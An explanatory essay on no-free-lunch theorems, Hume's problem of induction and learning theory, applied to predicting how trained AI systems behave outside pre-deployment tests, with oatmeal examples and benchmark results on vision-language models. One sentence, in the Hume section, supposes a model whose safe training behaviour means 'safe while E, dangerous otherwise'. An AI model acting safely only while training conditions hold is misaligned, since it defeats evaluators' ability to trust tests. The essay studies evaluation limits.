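# No-free-lunch theorems and the prediction of learned systems beyond their tests

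## Predicting a trained system beyond the conditions it was tested in

Before a developer releases an AI system, people test it on perhaps a few hundred or a hundred thousand inputs and record what it does with each. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a simple version of this procedure, in which a developer tries independent inputs one at a time, notes whether each output contains a failure, and at some point has to decide whether the system is safe to release. If the system has behaved well every time, what can the developer conclude about inputs unlike the ones tried?

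The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, seem relevant here. They show that no method of learning from data beats any other on unseen cases when performance is averaged over every possible problem.

Ordinary statistics answers part of the developer's question. A system that fails on 1% of inputs has a less than 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row, so a clean run of that length is decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1% on inputs from the same source as the test inputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this calculation to safety testing. Kaur argues that a conclusion about the system in use also requires test inputs that represent the inputs in use, and some reason to think that passing reflects a lasting property of the system rather than familiarity with the particular test items. Running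 more tests of the same kind provides neither. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how systems behave in the real world, and testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system might fail.

### What training does

A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote down. To make a trained system, a developer instead starts with a set of examples and a model, which is a formula containing many adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes the numbers little by little until the formula's outputs match the examples well. The resulting *trained system* is a function from inputs to outputs. It might take a photograph and return a label, or take a text and return the next word. It also returns an output for every input outside the examples, although nobody chose those outputs.

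Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a breakfast example small enough to check by hand. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl, and the learner has to predict which are tasty. The *target function* is the true relation between inputs and outputs, here the list of which kinds are tasty and which are not. The *training data* are the examples that the learner receives. Suppose it receives six kinds of bowl with their true labels, and the two missing kinds are both hot and reeking, one bright and one dull. *Loss* is the penalty for a prediction, given the truth. For yes-or-no questions the usual choice is zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A temperature forecaster might prefer the square of the error, which gives a loss of 9 for an error of three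 degrees.

Suppose that among the six kinds the hot bowls were tasty and the cold ones were not. Training could easily produce the function "tasty if hot", which makes no errors on the training data, but "tasty if hot and not reeking" makes none either. Four functions fit the data perfectly, one for each way of labelling the two missing kinds, and the six examples don't favour any of the four. The choice among them depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one function to others that fit the data equally well. A preference for short rules, for instance, would lead to "tasty if hot".

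With realistic inputs, a training set leaves most labels undetermined. *Limitations*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, explains that *m* yes-or-no features give 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible inputs, and a training set of *n* different inputs fixes the labels of exactly *n* of them. With twenty features and a thousand different examples, the labels of the other 1,047,576 inputs could still be anything.

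Suppose the correct rule for oatmeal is "tasty if hot and not reeking", but the trained system computes "tasty if hot". Its error rate depends on which inputs are counted. Its *off-training-set error*, the error rate on inputs that were not in the learner's data, is 100%, because it mislabels both of the missing kinds, the hot, reeking bowls. Its *i.i.d. risk* (for "independent and identically distributed") is the expected error on a new input drawn independently from the same distribution as the data, so it also covers kinds the learner has already seen. If all eight kinds are equally common, the risk is two in eight, or 25%. If hot, reeking bowls make up one breakfast in a hundred, the risk is only 1%.

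Then the kitchen changes supplier, and half of all bowls come out hot and reeking. This difference between the distribution of inputs in testing and in use is called *distribution shift*. The system still computes the same function, but it is now wrong at half of all breakfasts.

Most of learning theory works with i.i.d. risk. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains that he prefers the off-training-set measure because it sets aside the ability merely to reproduce the training data, which is usually not what anyone wants to know about a learning method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less sure that it is the better measure. When labels are partly random, so that the same kind of bowl is tasty only on some days, even a familiar input leaves something to estimate. The breakfast figures show, though, why a low i.i.d. risk gives little assurance about unfamiliar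 inputs.

### The system's induction and the evaluator's

Induction, in philosophy, is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The learner in the example infers from six labelled bowls to all eight. The *evaluator*, who tests the finished system, infers from the test results to what the system will do with further inputs. The system's *tested conditions* are the inputs and circumstances in which the evaluator or anyone else has observed it. The evaluator is trying to predict a different unknown function from the learner's, namely the trained system itself.

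So an evaluator who knows that training produced the rule "tasty if hot" can correctly predict that the system will recommend a hot, reeking bowl, even though that recommendation will be wrong.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked five leading models of the time to count the legs in pictures of 91 animals that had been given an extra leg (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals). The models had answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly, but on the altered animals they were right 2.12% of the time. For every question, the researchers had also specified in advance the wrong answer that common knowledge would suggest, such as four legs for a dog. Across all seven of their tasks, which included altered logos, flags and chessboards, 75.70% of the models' answers matched that wrong answer. The rate was lower, 43.45%, on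 grids of dots and tally marks that the researchers had invented, where only the neighbouring cells suggested a wrong answer.

An evaluator who extrapolated from the perfect scores alone would have been badly mistaken. On ordinary pictures, counting the legs and recalling the usual number give the same answer, just as the two oatmeal rules do on the six familiar kinds. The successful forecast was based on a guess about what the models had learned from training text and images in which dogs have four legs.

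Newer models still show the effect, though their answers are not always so easy to predict. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. On the altered pictures, the usual count made up 77% of the errors but only 39.1% of all answers, so an evaluator who predicted it every time would have been wrong more often than right. A better forecast would give the right answer a probability of about one half, the usual count about two fifths, and other answers the rest. Even those figures depend on the subject, since the models gave the usual count for 73% of altered bugs but only 9% of altered houses and other buildings. The main test was run with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but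 switching it on in four of the models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points.

The system's induction can also succeed when the evaluator's does not. Suppose a system has learned the truth about oatmeal perfectly, and an evaluator has seen its answers for the six familiar kinds but knows nothing about its training. The evaluator cannot tell from those answers what the system will answer for a hot, reeking bowl, even though the system has the answer right.

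Developers routinely make the same kind of inference as the evaluator. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example from safety cases, the documented arguments developers use to support the claim that a system is safe. An updated language model has predecessors that ran without trouble for over a year, and it does at least as well as they did on the same safety benchmarks, so people infer that it is safe too. The paper classes this as inductive reasoning, which depends on how representative the tests were and cannot guarantee future behaviour.

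A test result may support only narrow predictions. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) works through an invented audit in which a system passes a firm's check on its handling of termination clauses. The result supports predictions about other requests of the same type, with the same frozen configuration and review procedure, but not about another type of request, another office or a later version of the system. An evaluator has to make further assumptions to predict beyond those conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an internal model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and use that assumption to derive bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it.

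### Hume's argument

In 1748, David Hume asked what justifies predicting unobserved cases from observed ones. His example was bread. A person who has been nourished by bread expects another loaf of the same colour and consistence to nourish too, although nothing visible in a loaf reveals what makes it nourishing. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume grants that everybody draws this inference, but asks what reasoning leads from the past experience to the expectation. That reasoning would need a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Problem of Induction* calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume divides all reasoning into demonstration and reasoning from experience, and argues that neither can establish the principle.

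The first kind of argument is demonstration, which is proof by logic and abstract reasoning alone. A demonstration shows that denying its conclusion is a contradiction, but there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow, yet tastes of salt or feels like fire. It would be absurd to expect this, but we can conceive of it, so no proof can rule it out.

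Logic alone cannot prove that the resemblance is certain, or even that it is likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the argument also applies to the weaker claim, because there is no contradiction in supposing that inductive inference is *unlikely* to give correct conclusions.

The remaining way to justify the principle is by experience, since later events have so far resembled earlier ones. But concluding that they will continue to do so assumes that the unobserved resembles the observed, which is the point in dispute. A developer who trusts a new round of tests because earlier rounds turned out to be reliable is reasoning in the same circle. Some philosophers reply that the circle is harmless, because the argument only *uses* the inductive rule and doesn't assume as a premise that the rule is reliable. But as the encyclopedia entry explains, perverse rules can be supported in the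 same way. Consider the rule of expecting the opposite of what has mostly happened. Its predictions have mostly failed, so the rule implies that they will now succeed. Defenders of the circular argument accept this and claim only that the argument checks whether our beliefs are consistent with one another. They don't expect it to persuade a sceptic.

Scholars dispute how sceptical Hume meant to be. He thought that custom, a kind of natural instinct, carries people from past cases to new ones, and that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. Don Garrett and David Owen read his conclusion as psychological, that reasoning does not produce these beliefs. Most later readers have taken him to conclude that the beliefs lack justification. He does not claim on either reading that the next loaf will fail to nourish, or that it is as likely to poison as to feed. Even someone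 given the principle would have to decide which resemblance to carry forward. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes, in a variant of a riddle by Nelson Goodman, that safe responses in training are equally instances of "safe while E, dangerous otherwise", where E is any condition that holds in training and lapses at release.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical version of one part of Hume's argument, that logic alone cannot justify induction. For any rule that turns data into predictions, there are logically possible situations in which it does badly, so its success cannot follow from logic alone. The theorems add nothing to the other part, that justifying induction by experience is circular, and a sceptical conclusion needs both parts.

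However, an evaluator rarely starts from logic alone. Developers know a good deal about what their systems learned from and how, and the forecast about five-legged dogs used such knowledge. How much, if at all, do the no-free-lunch theorems limit what someone with this knowledge can rationally predict about a trained system's behaviour beyond its tested conditions?

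## The theorems that average over all problems

No-free-lunch theorems differ in what they average over. Wolpert proved the earliest version in 1992, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*. It shows that nobody can justify a correlation between fitting old data and predicting new data without assuming something about the world. So anyone who trains a neural network on examples and relies on it beyond those examples is making such an assumption, usually without stating it.

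Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, popularised a version in which a learner's good performance in some situations is balanced by equally bad performance in others. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Schaffer built on a preprint of *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, in which Wolpert (1996) showed that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" targets that favour the first as the second. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem for optimisation, the search for an input at which a function has a high or low value.

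### Counting the targets that remain

The oatmeal example is large enough for a proof. The six labels leave two bowls unlabelled, the bright one and the dull one, so there are four possible target functions, one for each way of labelling those two. Whatever an algorithm does with the six labels, it must make one of four predictions for the missing bowls. The table gives the off-training-set error of each prediction under each target.

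| Prediction | Truth: both tasty | Truth: only the bright one | Truth: only the dull one | Truth: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only the bright one | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only the dull one | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Every row contains one 0, two halves and one 1, so every algorithm is perfect on one target, half right on two and completely wrong on one, with an average error of 1/2. An algorithm that chooses its prediction at random is a mixture of rows, so its expected error also averages 1/2. The same table shows Schaffer's conservation law. If we measure performance as accuracy above or below one half, the entries in each row become +1/2, 0, 0 and −1/2, which add up to zero.

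The argument works for any number of missing inputs. If *k* are missing, 2<sup>*k*</sup> targets agree with the data. For any prediction and any set of missing inputs, exactly one of these targets makes the prediction wrong on that set and right on the rest, because flipping the predicted labels in the set gives that target. So the number of targets on which any prediction makes exactly *j* mistakes is the number of ways to choose *j* inputs from *k*. With ten missing inputs, there are 1,024 targets, and every prediction makes no mistakes on one of them, one mistake on ten and five mistakes on 252.

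The error rate still averages 1/2 if it is weighted by how common each missing input is, because the prediction for each input is wrong under exactly half of the targets. With *r* possible labels instead of two, the prediction is right under 1/*r* of the targets, so the average error is 1 − 1/*r*.

Replacing off-training-set error with i.i.d. risk changes the result, but usually by very little. If all eight kinds of bowl are equally common, a learner that repeats the six labels it has seen makes no mistakes on three quarters of breakfasts and is wrong on half of the rest on average, for a risk of 12.5%. A learner that contradicts all six labels has an average risk of 87.5%. The whole difference comes from the examples already seen, which make up very little of a realistic input space. With twenty yes-or-no features and a thousand different examples, a learner that repeats every label it has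 seen still has an average risk of 49.95%.

The proof gives equal weight to all the targets that agree with the data, but it does not show that this weighting is justified. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* accepts Schaffer's law but argues that adding up performance in this way is relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

### The general theorem and its four forms

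Martin Sewell's web page *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists four expected errors on which all algorithms are equal "on average": E(*C*|*d*), E(*C*|*m*), E(*C*|*f*,*d*) and E(*C*|*f*,*m*). Here *C* is the off-training-set error, *d* is the training data, *m* is the number of examples in the data and *f* is the target function, so E(*C*|*d*) is the expected error given the data. "On average" means something different for the first two than for the last two.

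E(*C*|*d*) and E(*C*|*m*) do not fix the target, so computing either requires a prior, which gives each target a probability before any data arrive. E(*C*|*d*) averages over the targets, weighting each by its probability given the data. E(*C*|*m*) also averages over the possible training sets of size *m*. If the prior is uniform, giving every possible target function the same probability, then all algorithms have the same E(*C*|*d*) and the same E(*C*|*m*). Under other priors, these values generally differ between algorithms.

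E(*C*|*f*,*d*) and E(*C*|*f*,*m*) hold the target fixed. For a deterministic algorithm, E(*C*|*f*,*d*) is just the algorithm's error, and algorithms differ in that. If every kind of bowl is tasty, a learner that always predicts "tasty" has an error of 0 and a learner that always predicts "not tasty" has an error of 1. E(*C*|*f*,*m*) averages over training sets, but the two learners still score 0 and 1. Their expected errors become equal only when we also average over all targets with equal weight. So the theorem does not imply that all algorithms do equally well on any particular problem.

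Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, sets out three conditions. The error must be off-training-set error. The labels in the data may be noisy, but they may depend on the target only through its values at the inputs in the data. The loss function must be *homogeneous*, meaning that every guess has the same collection of losses across the possible true values. Zero-one loss qualifies, since any guess has a loss of 0 for one true value and 1 for all the others. Under these conditions, the algorithms have the same distribution of errors as well as the same average, like the rows of the table.

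Outside the uniform case, an algorithm's expected error depends on how well its predictions match the probable targets. Suppose we have reason to give a probability of 70% to the target on which both missing bowls are tasty, and 10% to each of the other three. Predicting "both tasty" then has an expected error of 20%, while predicting "neither" has an expected error of 80%. In general, the expected error is a sum over all pairs of a prediction and a target. Each term multiplies the probability that the algorithm makes the prediction, the probability of the target given the data, and the error of that prediction on that target. Wolpert describes a learner that does well on this sum as "aligned" with the real world. The first probability depends only on the algorithm and the second only on the world, and the mathematics alone does not make them match.

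Wolpert answers the objection that the real world is not uniformly random with a further theorem, which averages over priors instead of targets. Take a single missing bowl, and let *p* be the prior probability that it is tasty. The learner that predicts "tasty" has an expected error of 1 − *p*, and its opposite has an expected error of *p*. If *p* ranges evenly from 0 to 1, both average 1/2. The same holds with more targets, because an even average over all priors gives every target the same average probability. Almost every value of *p* favours one of the two learners, but we can't tell which without knowing whether *p* is above or below one half. So to prefer an algorithm, we have to assume something about what structure the world has, not just that it has some.

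### Searching for a good input

In a search problem, we can look up the function's value at any point, but each lookup takes effort. An engineer who wants the wing shape with the least drag may have to build and test each candidate. Wolpert and Macready define a search algorithm as a rule that takes the points visited so far and their values, and returns a new point to visit. The set of points *X* and the set of possible values *Y* are both finite, as they are on any digital computer.

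Many practical algorithms return to points they have already visited. Wolpert and Macready ignore the repeats and compare algorithms after they have visited the same number of distinct points. Performance can be any measure that depends only on the sequence of values seen, such as the lowest value so far, which excludes running time.

For any two algorithms *a* and *b*, any number of steps *m* and any sequence of *m* values, the theorem is

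Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(sequence | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(sequence | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where the sum runs over all possible functions from *X* to *Y*. A deterministic algorithm either produces the sequence on a given function or doesn't, so each probability is 0 or 1 and the sum simply counts functions.

If each of three points has the value 0 or 1, there are only eight possible functions, and we can write each as three digits. One algorithm visits point 1 first, then point 2 if it found a 0 or point 3 if it found a 1. It sees the sequence 0, 1 on two functions, 010 and 011. Another algorithm, which always visits point 3 and then point 2, also sees this sequence on two functions, 010 and 110.

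The general proof is by induction on the number of points visited. Suppose there are |*X*| points and |*Y*| possible values. The algorithm first visits some point and finds a value there. The function can take any value at each of the other |*X*| − 1 points, so exactly |*Y*|<sup>|*X*|−1</sup> functions produce any given first value, wherever the algorithm starts.

Now suppose that every sequence of *m* values comes from |*Y*|<sup>|*X*|−*m*</sup> functions under every algorithm. Since the algorithm is deterministic, each sequence determines which points it has visited and which point it visits next. That next point is new, and the values found so far place no restriction on the value there. The functions that produced the sequence therefore divide into |*Y*| equal groups, one for each value the algorithm might find next. So every sequence of *m* + 1 values comes from |*Y*|<sup>|*X*|−*m*−1</sup>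 functions under every algorithm. The result extends to algorithms that choose their next point at random.

One odd consequence of the theorem is that hill climbing and hill descending find equally high values when averaged over all functions. This is odd because hill climbing moves from a point to a neighbour with a higher value, while hill descending moves to one with a lower value, so hill climbing seems an obviously better way to look for a maximum. Wolpert and Macready also warn against reading much into an algorithm's reported success on a few sample problems, because an algorithm that beats random search on some class of problems must do worse than random search on the rest.

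### Which sets of problems put all algorithms level

The search theorem sums over every function, but Wolpert and Macready remarked that it also holds if we sum only over the functions that rearrange one fixed list of values. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all search algorithms have the same average performance over a set of equally likely functions, for every measure of performance, if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that if the set contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's values among the points.

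The condition is sufficient because the induction still works. After an algorithm has seen some of the values on the list, the remaining values occur in every possible order at the points it hasn't visited, so it makes no difference which point it visits next.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose a set contains a function *f* but lacks some rearrangement *g* of it. One algorithm visits all the points in a fixed order and finds some sequence of values on *f*. Since *g* has the same values in other places, a second algorithm can visit the points in an order that produces this sequence on *g* and on no other function. Within the set, the first algorithm finds the sequence only on *f*, and the second never finds it, so a performance measure that rewards exactly this sequence gives the two algorithms different scores.

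Four functions assign 0 or 1 to three points in a row so that the values never decrease from left to right: 000, 001, 011 and 111. This set contains 001 but not 100, so it is not closed under permutation. An algorithm that tries to find a 1 by checking only one point succeeds on three of the four functions if it checks the right-hand end, but on only one if it checks the left-hand end.

According to the abstract of their 2001 paper on no-free-lunch theorems, Igel and Toussaint proved that the number of closed sets is negligible compared with the number of all possible sets of functions. For example, the eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points fall into four classes: one function has no 1s, three have one, three have two, and one has three. Shuffling the points can turn a function into any other member of its class but never into a member of another class, so a closed set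 must include all of a class or none of it. That gives 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 nonempty closed sets among 2<sup>8</sup> − 1 = 255 nonempty sets, or about 6%.

With eight points, as in the oatmeal example, there are 256 functions in nine classes. Only 511 of the about 10<sup>77</sup> sets of functions are closed. In general, the number of classes is the number of ways to choose |*X*| items out of |*X*| + |*Y*| − 1, which grows far more slowly than the number of functions.

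Igel and Toussaint also argue that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form closed sets. This is plausible, since nearby points usually have similar values in practical problems, and shuffling the values destroys that similarity. The count by itself is weak evidence about the real world, because it gives every set of functions equal weight. It also doesn't help in choosing an algorithm, because almost every set favours some algorithms, but which ones depends on the set.

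A closed set can also be very simple to describe. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley pointed out that the no-free-lunch result doesn't depend on whether the functions in the set are compressible (have short descriptions). A function with exactly one 1 can be described very briefly by stating where the 1 is, but no algorithm is better than any other at finding it. With three points, every algorithm needs two looks on average.

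Closure under permutation guarantees that all search algorithms perform equally on average, but it doesn't guarantee this for learners. For example, the set of eight functions that each label exactly one of the eight kinds of oatmeal "tasty" is closed under permutation. A learner that sees the labels of six kinds and always predicts "not tasty" for the other two is perfect on six of the functions and half wrong on two, so its average error is 1/8. A learner that always predicts "tasty" has an average error of 7/8. Learners perform equally only if the possible labels of each unseen input are equally likely given the data, and here "not tasty" is more likely.

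### Exceptions

In *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) examined how algorithms differ before anyone assumes anything about the target. One source of differences is the loss function. Wolpert (1995) had already noted that algorithms are not all equal under squared error, which is not a homogeneous loss. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 degrees. A guess of 2 has a squared error of 1, 0 or 1, which averages 2/3, while a guess of 1 has a squared error of 0, 1 or 4, which averages 5/3. Guessing the middle value is therefore better on average, even though no temperature is more likely than the others.

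This advantage does not come from learning, because a forecaster who guesses 2 every day without looking at any data gets all of it. Wolpert states more generally that, even under such loss functions, any algorithm is equivalent on average to a "randomized" version of itself.

Algorithms can also differ when we compare them on one target at a time. Suppose each kind of bowl is sweet, salty or plain, and the data omit only one kind. For that kind, algorithm A predicts "sweet", and algorithm B picks one of the three answers at random. B's expected error is 2/3 whatever the right answer is. A's error is 0 if the answer is "sweet" and 1 if it is "salty" or "plain". Both average 2/3 over the three targets, as the theorem requires, but A beats B by 2/3 on one target and loses by 1/3 on each of the other two.

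Wolpert and Macready call this a *head-to-head minimax distinction*. They use a search problem with three points and three values to prove that it can also arise between two deterministic algorithms, but they add that nobody knew how common or how large such asymmetries are. Whether the asymmetry is a reason to use A is debatable. Wolpert wrote in 2021 that it is no reason under the most conventional versions of Bayesian decision theory, which ranks options by expected loss. That seems right in the example, since someone who thinks the three answers are equally likely expects the same loss from A as from B.

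The last exception is co-evolutionary search, in which candidates compete with one another and the aim is to produce a good competitor. Wolpert and Macready showed in 2005 that some algorithms for such problems are better than others on average over all problems. A small game illustrates how. It has two strategies, *a* and *b*, and two possible opponents. Each strategy either wins or loses against each opponent, so there are four results and sixteen possible games. We want a strategy that beats both opponents, and we may watch *a* play the first opponent before choosing.

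One rule is to keep *a* if it wins the trial and switch to *b* if it loses. Strategy *a* wins the trial in eight of the sixteen games, and in four of those it also beats the second opponent. In the eight games where *a* loses the trial, *b* beats both opponents in two, so the rule succeeds in six games. The opposite rule, which drops *a* after a win and keeps it after a loss, succeeds in only two, because a strategy that has lost once cannot beat both opponents. Unlike off-training-set error, the goal here depends partly on the result we have already seen.

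### Cross-validation and its opposite

The best-known illustration of the learning theorem concerns *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. A researcher sets aside part of the training data, trains each candidate algorithm on the rest, and tests it on the part set aside. After repeating this with different parts, the researcher picks the candidate with the lowest error and trains it on all the data. *Anti-cross-validation* is the same procedure except that the researcher picks the candidate with the highest error. Once the list of candidates is fixed, each procedure turns training data into predictions, so each is a learning algorithm. The theorem implies that both have the same average off-training-set error.

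Wolpert's 2021 example uses two simple candidate rules. For every input missing from the data, the majority rule predicts the more common label and the anti-majority rule predicts the less common one. Suppose all six familiar kinds of oatmeal were tasty. If we leave out one bowl at a time, the majority rule gets every left-out bowl right and the anti-majority rule gets every one wrong. So cross-validation picks the majority rule and predicts that both missing kinds are tasty, while anti-cross-validation picks the anti-majority rule and predicts that neither is. These are the first and last rows of the table. Anti-cross-validation is correct on the target where the two missing kinds, which are hot and reeking, are disgusting. The theorem gives that target as much weight as the one where all eight kinds are tasty.

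A prior can favour one procedure over the other. If the only possible targets were "everything is tasty" and "nothing is tasty", cross-validation would always be right and anti-cross-validation always wrong. But if one prior favours cross-validation, some other prior must favour anti-cross-validation. With these two candidates the procedures always make opposite predictions, so their error rates add up to one. Cross-validation therefore does worse than a coin toss under any prior where anti-cross-validation does better.

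The result caused some dispute. In 1996, Zhu and Rohwer tried to present a simple problem on which cross-validation is inefficient. Goutte (1997) replied in *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation* that a stricter use of cross-validation can give the expected results on simple examples.

In 1995 Wolpert concluded that, under one "very natural restriction" of the class of learning algorithms, people should use anti-cross-validation. He does not recommend it for general use in his later chapter *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, where he writes that "it is hard to imagine any scientist who would not prefer" cross-validation and that it is difficult to produce targets on which anti-cross-validation wins. He also denies that the theorems advocate a uniform distribution over problems, which he uses only to prove results. He claims that the preference for cross-validation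 must correspond to some assumption about which problems occur. Nobody has managed to write this assumption down, yet researchers don't argue about it as they do about most others, such as the assumption that targets are smooth.

Wolpert and Macready prove a related result that is closer to the evaluator's problem, because it holds the function fixed and averages over algorithms. Suppose two search algorithms have each visited some points of a function, and a user must choose which to continue. Averaged over all pairs of algorithms that would have produced the observed results, continuing the one that has found better values leads to the same performance on new points as continuing the other, even though it seems the more sensible policy.

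The reason resembles the counting argument for oatmeal. A deterministic search algorithm amounts to a list that gives the next point to visit for each possible history of points and values. The user has seen only the entries for the histories that occurred, and among all possible algorithms the later entries could be anything. Wolpert and Macready conclude that to choose intelligently, the user has to consider which algorithms they are choosing between, as well as the function. For example, someone who knows that one of the two is a hill climber knows a great deal about the rest of its list.

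## No-free-lunch results without the average

The theorems of Wolpert, Schaffer and others weight every problem in some large set equally, and a critic can reject that weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask what it could mean for a learning problem to have a probability. If the probability is a degree of belief, nobody has to adopt a uniform distribution, which amounts to being certain that we can learn nothing about unseen cases from examples. If it is a physical chance, some process would have to generate learning problems at random, and they see little reason to believe that one exists. So they think Wolpert needs to justify the uniform weighting and has not done so.

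But the critic still has to accept that every algorithm in the oatmeal table is completely wrong on some target, and that another row has a 0 in that target's column. We can see this in the table without weighting the targets.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald generalize this to *data-only algorithms*, learning methods whose output depends only on the data. Every data-only algorithm performs badly in some situation where another data-only algorithm performs well, so none is universal.

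Whether the statement is true depends on which situations are possible and what counts as performing well. If every possible kitchen made only tasty oatmeal, the algorithm that always predicts "tasty" would be universal. A weak enough standard of success also makes the statement false. Suppose each of the eight kinds of bowl has a fixed label, and an algorithm only has to bring its i.i.d. risk close to zero given enough examples. Then an algorithm that remembers labels succeeds whatever the labels are. The theorems below show that the statement holds for several more demanding problems.

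### The textbook theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a version for i.i.d. risk. A learner receives *m* examples drawn independently from some distribution, where *m* is less than half the number of possible inputs. For any such learner, there is a distribution on which its expected risk is at least 1/4, even though some function labels every input correctly. A learner that always returns that function has zero risk on the same distribution.

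The proof uses 2*m* equally common inputs and no others. There are 2<sup>2*m*</sup> ways to label these inputs, and each is a possible target. A training set of *m* examples contains at most *m* different inputs, so at least half of the 2*m* inputs are missing from it.

As in the oatmeal table, any prediction the learner makes for a missing input is wrong for half of the targets that agree with the training data. Since at least half of the inputs are missing, the learner's risk averages at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 over the targets. This is true for every choice of training inputs, so the expected risk also averages at least 1/4, and at least one target must have an expected risk of at least 1/4.

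This proof averages over targets with equal weights only to show that a bad one exists, so its conclusion holds even if most of the targets are absurd.

An expected risk of 1/4 might come from a few disastrous training sets, so the book also bounds how often the learner does badly. With probability at least 1/7, its risk is at least 1/8. If that probability were below 1/7, the expected risk would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8, which is 1/4.

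The bound gets worse as the training data cover less of the input space. If there are at least *k* times as many inputs as examples, some distribution gives the learner an expected risk of at least 1/2 − 1/(2*k*). As *k* grows, this bound approaches 1/2, the expected risk of tossing a coin. Hirata (2025) formalised the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* so that a computer can check the proof.

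The bad distribution depends on the size of the training set as well as on the learner. On a finite set of inputs, a learner that remembers labels will do well on any one of these distributions given enough more examples. With infinitely many inputs, no number of examples is enough for every distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David say that the set of all functions is then not *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct"), meaning that no algorithm has a training set size that makes its risk probably small for every target and distribution.

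### VC dimension

Knowing that the target belongs to some smaller class of functions helps the learner only if the no-free-lunch proof fails inside that class.

For example, suppose that oatmeal is tasty if and only if it is hotter than some unknown temperature. There are infinitely many possible targets, one for each temperature, but from a single tasty bowl at 60 degrees the learner can infer that every hotter bowl is tasty too. The proof needs a set of inputs where the labels of some do not constrain the labels of the rest.

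A class of functions *shatters* a set of inputs if every way of labelling those inputs agrees with some function in the class. The temperature rules shatter any single bowl, since the threshold can lie above or below its temperature. They cannot shatter two bowls, because no threshold labels the cooler one tasty and the hotter one not. The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is 1 for the temperature rules and 2 for rules of the form "tasty if between two temperatures", because no rule of that form labels the coolest and hottest of three bowls tasty and the middle one not.

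If a class shatters a set of 2*m* inputs, every labelling of that set is a possible target, so the proof applies unchanged. A learner with *m* examples can do badly even when the target is guaranteed to be in the class. If the class shatters sets of every size, no number of examples is enough to prevent this.

Conversely, if the VC dimension is finite, a learner that picks the function in the class with the fewest errors on the training data will probably come close to the best function in the class, given enough examples. The number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. The VC dimension can be very different from the number of adjustable parameters in the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of functions, built from a sine wave, that has only one adjustable parameter but an infinite VC dimension.

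### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published a result of the same kind in 1963. It was an objection to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to measure by formal rules how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) writes in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap to be trying to specify a "universal learning machine" and argued that none is possible.

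Suppose we eat one bowl of oatmeal a day and record a 1 if it is tasty and a 0 if it isn't. A prediction rule takes the record so far and predicts the next entry. The rule is *computable* if a program could carry it out, and a sequence is computable if a program could print it entry by entry. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sums up Putnam's requirements for a universal rule in two conditions. The rule must eventually detect every computable pattern, and it must itself be computable.

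No rule can meet both. For any computable rule, we can build a record that makes it wrong every day. We run the rule before the first breakfast, when the record is empty, and make the first entry the opposite of its prediction (0 if it predicts 1, and 1 if it predicts 0). We then run the rule on this one-entry record, make the second entry the opposite of what it predicts, and continue in this way forever.

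The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running the rule and reversing each answer. A second computable rule can therefore predict the sequence perfectly by running that program and outputting the next entry.

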